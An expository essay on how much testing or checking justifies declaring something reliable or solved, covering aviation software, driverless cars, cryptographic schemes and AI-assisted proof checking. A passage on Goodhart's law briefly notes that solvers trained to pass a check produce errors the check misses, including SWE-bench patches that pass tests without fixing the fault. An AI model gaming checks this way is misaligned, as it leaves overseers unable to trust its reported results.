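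The two trials had verified the watch, and the Board was right that they hadn't verified a method of making copies. But if working copies were part of the test, Parliament should have said so in 1714. Harrison appealed to George III, and in 1773, when he was 80, Parliament paid him a further £8,750.

### The zero-failure rule

Two voyages were enough to measure H4's accuracy because a clock's error builds up every day. Confirming that a system almost never fails is much harder, because a good one produces no failures to measure during the trial.

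Suppose a system fails at random, on average λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a run with no failures, we can ask how large λ could be before that run would have been an unlikely piece of luck. If we count anything below 5% as unlikely, the limit is where

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trial.

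Aviation regulators set a far stricter target, about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for failures that could destroy an airliner. A tester would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure to confirm that by trial, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy running, or 340 years with a thousand running at once.

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all the systems together. They then assumed there were at most 100 ways for the systems to cause a disaster and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

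Littlewood and Strigini point out that at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering that particular failure in 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement. This implies that the fleet flies about 10⁸ hours in its whole working life, a thirtieth of the time the trial would need, so even a perfect record until the last aircraft retired would not confirm the target. The fleet could confirm the combined limit of 10⁻⁷ after about nine years without a disaster of this kind, but it would be carrying passengers throughout.

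### Attempts to shorten the trial

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

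Butler and Finelli examined whether tracking how a program improves as testers remove its faults could shorten the trial. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first few faults. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

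Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure the modest reliability of each version and calculate the much higher reliability of the three combined. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

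Testers also can't establish independence by watching for joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the voting system would fail about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times higher, testers would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a joint failure in a century of testing, so they would probably conclude that the versions were independent.

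Faster computers have helped somewhat. About twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in a short article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that engineers can now simulate far longer trials. But then they have to trust the simulator and whatever decides whether each output is right. If there is one chance in a thousand that the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation, a billion more simulated hours won't reduce that chance.

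What an observer believed before the trial therefore matters a great deal. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 good hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and expects a million must have had good reason to expect it already.

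Both papers concluded that testing could not confirm such reliability before a system went into use. Littlewood and Strigini added that engineers might meet the target but not know it until the product had been in service for a very long time. Until then, the problem would be solved, but neither the engineers nor the regulator could know it.

### What regulators accept

Regulators approve aircraft anyway, based largely on how manufacturers design and build them. The FAA requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Where a system is too complex to test in every state, the manufacturer may rely on *development assurance*, which means showing that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of an error would be, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from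 the European regulator, takes the same approach, in which the developer meets a list of objectives for the software's level of criticality and keeps records that show it.

This replaces a check of the product with a check of the process, much as the Board of Longitude wanted evidence about a way of making watches. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the policy. As they described it, regulators require a very low failure rate, recognise that nobody can prove it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". By their formula, a process that had succeeded on all 98 of its projects would still have a 1% chance of falling short on the next. Success here means that the software actually is as reliable as required, so nobody would know that the first 98 had succeeded.

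The best reply is the safety record. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. This record is good evidence for the whole practice, including backup systems and trained pilots, but much weaker evidence that a particular new program fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA also doesn't treat the calculated probability as sufficient by itself.

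Another approach is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a guideline for British nuclear plants that nobody could assume safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the zero-failure rule, about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim at that limit, and engineers can run that many. This seems more honest, though it depends on the other mechanisms not failing at the same time. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that requirements had instead become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

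### 275 million miles

For driverless cars the standard is lower, because human drivers fail much more often than airliners do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. The zero-failure rule gives

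3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if it was similar to the human one, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before people began to use them. A companion article, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warned that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were already on the road.

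Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but it doesn't settle the question they asked. Their figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and the human rate includes deaths that weren't the driver's fault. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Whether such a death counts against Waymo makes a large difference when the expected total is about three.

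The mileage is much better evidence about injuries, which are more common. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, one would expect about 208 over 270 million miles. With numbers that large, an 82% reduction can't plausibly be luck, although it could reflect an unsuitable comparison group.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reports that several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to offer more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

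This decision is consistent with the 82%. The freeway incidents involved no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash statistics, and a regulator who looked only at those statistics would have found nothing wrong. The total of 270 million miles also gives little information about conditions that make up a small part of it. Suppose 10 million of the miles had been on freeways, with no deaths. The upper bound on the death rate there would be 30 per 100 million miles, nearly 30 times the human average. Far fewer miles would have been driven through freeway construction closures.

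Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so others are likely to repeat a mistake that one makes in an unusual situation. The rule assumes that failures are independent, which can be wrong, as when several cars enter the same closure. Correcting the software creates another difficulty, because the old miles were driven with the old version and, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fix can introduce a new fault. If every update reset the count to zero, no developer who kept improving a car could ever finish the trial. In practice one has to judge how much of the old record still applies, which depends on knowing what changed.

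### Schemes that have survived attack

In cryptography, a *digital signature* lets anyone confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Even billions of uses without a failure would be poor evidence that a signature scheme is secure, because a forger looks for its weakest point rather than waiting for a random failure.

Nobody can currently rule out such a weakness by proof either. A proof that no fast method of forgery exists would also prove that P ≠ NP. Designers instead show that forging a signature would require solving some problem that people believe to be hard. They then publish the scheme and invite others to attack it, and if nobody succeeds for long enough, people begin to trust it. (The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait relies on critics in a similar way.)

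HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, reduces the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times less. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

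Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior opinion suggests that two years was never strong evidence. A scheme that has lasted two years has an even chance of lasting two more and a one-in-six chance of lasting another ten. The formula is crude because it ignores what reviewers know about which kinds of scheme have failed before. It also assumes that future attackers will be about as capable as past ones, which was no longer true by 2026.

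The number of years a scheme has survived is a poor measure of the effort spent attacking it. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on an idea from 2011, had reached the fourth round of a US standards competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew, so a decade of failed attacks by people who didn't know it was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

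The review of HAWK served its purpose, because candidates are published so that such attacks can be found before anyone depends on them, and nobody had yet deployed the scheme. The case suggests that reviewers should report what they tried, with which tools and for how long, as well as how many years have passed. If they ran the strongest available models against every candidate, survival would be better evidence of security against attackers with those models, though not against attackers with later ones.

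Someone who needs signatures now can also sign each message with two schemes based on different mathematics. The recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. As with the three versions of a program, the benefit depends on the two not failing together, and a model that can find a weakness in one may be able to find one in the other.

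## How much checking justifies declaring a problem solved?

Anyone whose checks can go wrong has to decide whether a problem is solved without being certain, just as someone who needs a digital signature scheme today has to choose one before anybody knows whether it is secure. Whether to declare the problem solved depends on how likely the proposed solution is to be right, and on how much harm would come from accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a right one.

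### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1% of the candidates a judge receives are right, and her check passes 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right, and 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those pass as well. The probability that a candidate that passed is right is therefore

95/(95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The check is quite accurate, but wrong candidates are so common that most of those that pass are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the general form. The odds on a candidate are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and

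odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right candidates that pass)/(share of wrong candidates that pass).

Here the odds start at 1 to 99, and a pass multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. If a second check is equally good and independent of the first, passing it multiplies the odds by 19 again. The odds are then 361 to 99, a probability of about 78%. Passing a third such check would raise the probability to 98.6%.

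The likelihood that a solution was right before it was checked matters as much as the check itself. If half of the candidates from some source are right, passing a single check can make the next one 95% likely to be right. So an editor may be justified in asking for less checking when an author's earlier proofs have held up.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measure a check by how much work it leaves for human experts. In their example, experts would have to read 590 candidates to find 95 correct ones, or about six for each correct one. Without the check, they would have to read a hundred.

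### Checkers with the same blind spot

The 78% figure depends on the two checks being independent. Suppose instead that 4% of wrong candidates contain an error that neither checker can detect. Each checker can still pass 5% of wrong candidates overall, so testing them separately would reveal nothing unusual. But 396 of the 9,900 wrong candidates pass both checks because of the shared blind spot, and about one more passes by chance. Only about 90 right candidates pass both, so the second pass raises the probability that a candidate is right from 16% to less than 19%. A third pass from a checker with the same blind spot would lower that probability slightly, because the checker would reject a few of the remaining right candidates and almost none of the wrong ones.

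People share blind spots, as when readers of Kempe's proof missed its flaw for eleven years, and so do AI models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. Using different models helped, whereas running the same model again found nothing new. But all eleven systems missed the remaining seven errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss even one of the same errors would have been less than 2%. All seven were omissions, such as the deletion of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

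Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an AI-assisted proof that Liu and two colleagues had of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with leading AI models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a program Liu helped develop, then found an error using an older model. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only once in 4,096 times. OSVerify probably succeeded because it works differently, splitting a proof into parts, looking for errors in each part, and having a separate agent judge every error it reports.

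A person and a model may also miss different things. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of 50 statements that people had already translated into a formal language and reviewed. AI models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, they found that the theorem in the original paper was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

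### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a candidate is right, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and refusing it has an expected cost of pR. It is therefore better to accept when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which means when

p > A/(A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half.

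Suppose a website lists open problems, and wrongly marking one as solved wastes 10 hours of readers' time before someone corrects it, while wrongly leaving it open wastes 40 hours because people work on a question that already has an answer. Marking a problem as solved then wastes less time on average if the proposed solution has more than a 10/50, or 20%, chance of being correct. In the earlier example, one pass doesn't quite reach that threshold, but two independent passes do, even though more than one in five of the resulting "solved" labels will be wrong.

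The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules contain no way to take back a prize. If paying for a wrong proof is 99 times as bad as making the author of a correct one wait, the institute should pay only when a proof is at least 99% likely to be correct. A proof that has passed three independent checks falls just short of this, and passing a fourth raises the probability to 99.9%.

These figures are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A declaration that people can easily withdraw has a lower A, so it needs less checking. For example, mistakenly treating HAWK as a serious candidate did little harm, because its designers withdrew it before anyone had deployed it.

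The threshold also helps the judge decide whether to check again, because another check is worth doing only if its result could change what the judge does. With these checks, a failure cancels out a pass, so a candidate that passed twice and then failed would be back at 16%, and the website would change its label. For the prize, a third check is pointless unless the institute is willing to do a fourth, since neither result of the third would justify an award.

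### Trying until something passes

A solver can also get past a check by trying often enough. If a check passes 1% of wrong candidates, the probability that at least one of 100 wrong candidates passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A check's false positives matter most when the judge sees only the candidate that passed. Suppose a solver gets half of its problems right at the first attempt and can't solve the other half at all, and that the check passes every right answer and has a 1% chance of passing each wrong one. If the solver has one attempt per problem, about 99% of the answers that pass are right. If it can try 100 times and submit whatever passes, only about 61% are. The judge should therefore ask how many attempts there were, or apply a fresh check that the solver hasn't tried. A fresh check with the same error rate would bring the figure back above 99%, provided that its errors are independent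 of the first check's and the solver can't keep resubmitting until it passes both.

Choosing the best of several attempts can still be worthwhile. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had the AI model o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems and then select one. About 26% of all its proofs were right. When it graded the proofs one at a time and chose one with a good grade, 36% of its choices were right. When it compared them in pairs, as in a tournament, 47% were right, which is nearly double the rate without selection but still leaves more than half of its choices wrong.

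The problem in these examples arises without anyone trying to deceive the judge, and it gets worse when people train or pay a solver to pass. Under *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training a solver makes whatever passes more common, including errors that the check tends to miss. The 1% false-pass rate may have been measured on ordinary wrong candidates, which the trained solver no longer produces. This may partly explain why patches can pass SWE-bench's tests without fixing the fault.

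False acceptances can also compound. Liu describes systems in which many AI agents work on one problem and share a store of lemmas that a checker has accepted. If the checker is weak, false lemmas accumulate and later work relies on them. If each accepted lemma independently has a 99% chance of being true, and a proof uses 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are true is only about 61%.

### AI models as checkers of proofs

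Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as right or wrong. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. About a tenth of the proofs were marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge makes a mistake with probability e, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which makes e about 5%.

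On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote of five runs. If the human judges are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect checker would disagree with them that often. Allowing for this, GPT-5's error rate is about 6%, or 5% with voting, about the same as a human judge's. But the judges' mistakes may not have been independent. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error, and two people can easily overlook the same one. In that case, the judges' error rate is higher than 5%. GPT-5's could then be lower than 6%, because the judges would be wrong in more of its disagreements with them, or higher, if it overlooks the same errors they do.

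The models do less well at giving partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and had two human experts and 20 models mark them out of seven. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. In a university course described in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), human markers often disagreed with each other because one had missed an error, whereas the model often found the error but penalised it more heavily than the humans did.

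Matching human graders is also less impressive on research problems, where human graders agree less with each other. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders who rated progress on research-level questions from 0 to 3 gave the same mark in only 56.2% of comparisons.

Combining several models helps less than one might hope. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap models 1,000 olympiad proofs, each with a correct solution for comparison. When all three had to pass a proof, about one in seven of the proofs they passed had failed with the human graders. The published rates imply that the three models individually passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the wrong proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed only about 0.5% of them, but they passed nearly 7%. (Some of these may have been borderline cases or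 the human graders' own mistakes.)

About a third of Grayzel's proofs were right. If only 1% had been, about one in ten of the proofs that passed the same unanimous rule would have been right. A checker's record on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it on a famous open problem, unless one also knows what share of the attempts on that problem are correct.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting barely improved a model's checking, while rejecting a proof if any run found a flaw helped a lot. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a certain error, the chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is 97%, while the chance that a majority does is only 5%. But false alarms add up too. If each run has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct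 proof, rejecting a proof when any of ten runs reports a flaw will reject 40% of correct proofs.

Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, particularly in mathematics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel assessed the problems that AI reviewers reported in papers with no planted errors. The panel judged 30% of the mathematical problems reported in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers to be clearly false, compared with 3% of general comments.

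This is why OSVerify has a separate agent to judge whether each reported error is real and serious. Nie and colleagues, who developed the program, tested it on attempts at research-level problems, allowing it to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker. Majority-style voting rejected 36% of the wrong solutions, while OSVerify rejected 58%, or 62% after extra training. If 1% of solutions were correct, experts would read about 40 for each correct one they found, compared with 68 after voting. They would have much less to read, but nearly all of the remaining candidates would still be wrong.

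### When the answer key is wrong

All these error rates assume that the human verdicts are right. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had accepted. In nine, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed. In another nine it had found a minor issue, and in only two was its objection nonsense. For a much smaller model, 18 out of 20 objections were nonsense. So a disagreement between a model and the graders can be evidence against either one, depending on which is more reliable.

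The answer key for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) originally contained several errors. The test has 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of the disputed answers were marked right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

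Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. Suppose the solver is wrong 2% of the time and the answer key 5% of the time, independently. When exactly one of them is wrong, the probability that it is the key is

(0.98 × 0.05)/(0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 72%.

As solvers improve, a failed check becomes more likely to mean that the check is wrong, not the solution. However, rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal a mistake that the solver and the answer key share. Such mistakes are probably rare here, since both would have to arrive at the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

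The pattern appears in more than one set of problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 cases from three older benchmarks in which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only four. In one of the others, the grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it.

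### Between yes and no

A yes-or-no declaration applies one threshold to everybody, although people who use a result have different things at stake. A mathematician looking for ideas can reasonably work with a lemma that is 60% likely to be true, but a bank can't rely on an encryption scheme that is 60% likely to be secure. A judge can avoid setting one threshold for both by stating what people have checked and what they haven't.

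A mathematician whose proof depends on an unproved statement can announce a *conditional result*, a proof that a theorem holds if that statement does. For decades, number theorists proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. People can check such a proof completely, so the only doubt is about the assumption, which is stated openly. But the doubt grows with each added assumption. If a theorem depends on three independent conjectures, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%.

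*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses the status "verification incomplete" for a chapter in which neither of two assessments confirmed an error, but one found the argument too compressed to check fully. This status is more useful than "probably right" because the critical assessment identified the steps that need more detail, so the authors know what to add and the next reader knows which steps to check.

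A judge can also accept a result provisionally. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 worked somewhat like this, intentionally or not. According to Liu, about half of the papers were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. There are probably many more mistakes, since OSVerify found at least one in each of the eleven papers its developers tested. Experts confirmed those mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

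Accepting a result provisionally is safe only if everyone who has relied on it learns when it is withdrawn. Pharos, one of the multi-agent systems Liu describes, stores its accepted lemmas in a network that records which lemmas depend on which others. In one project it accepted 273 lemmas, revoked one, and then proved it again. The final proof needed only four of the 273, so anyone who doubts the theorem can start by checking those four.
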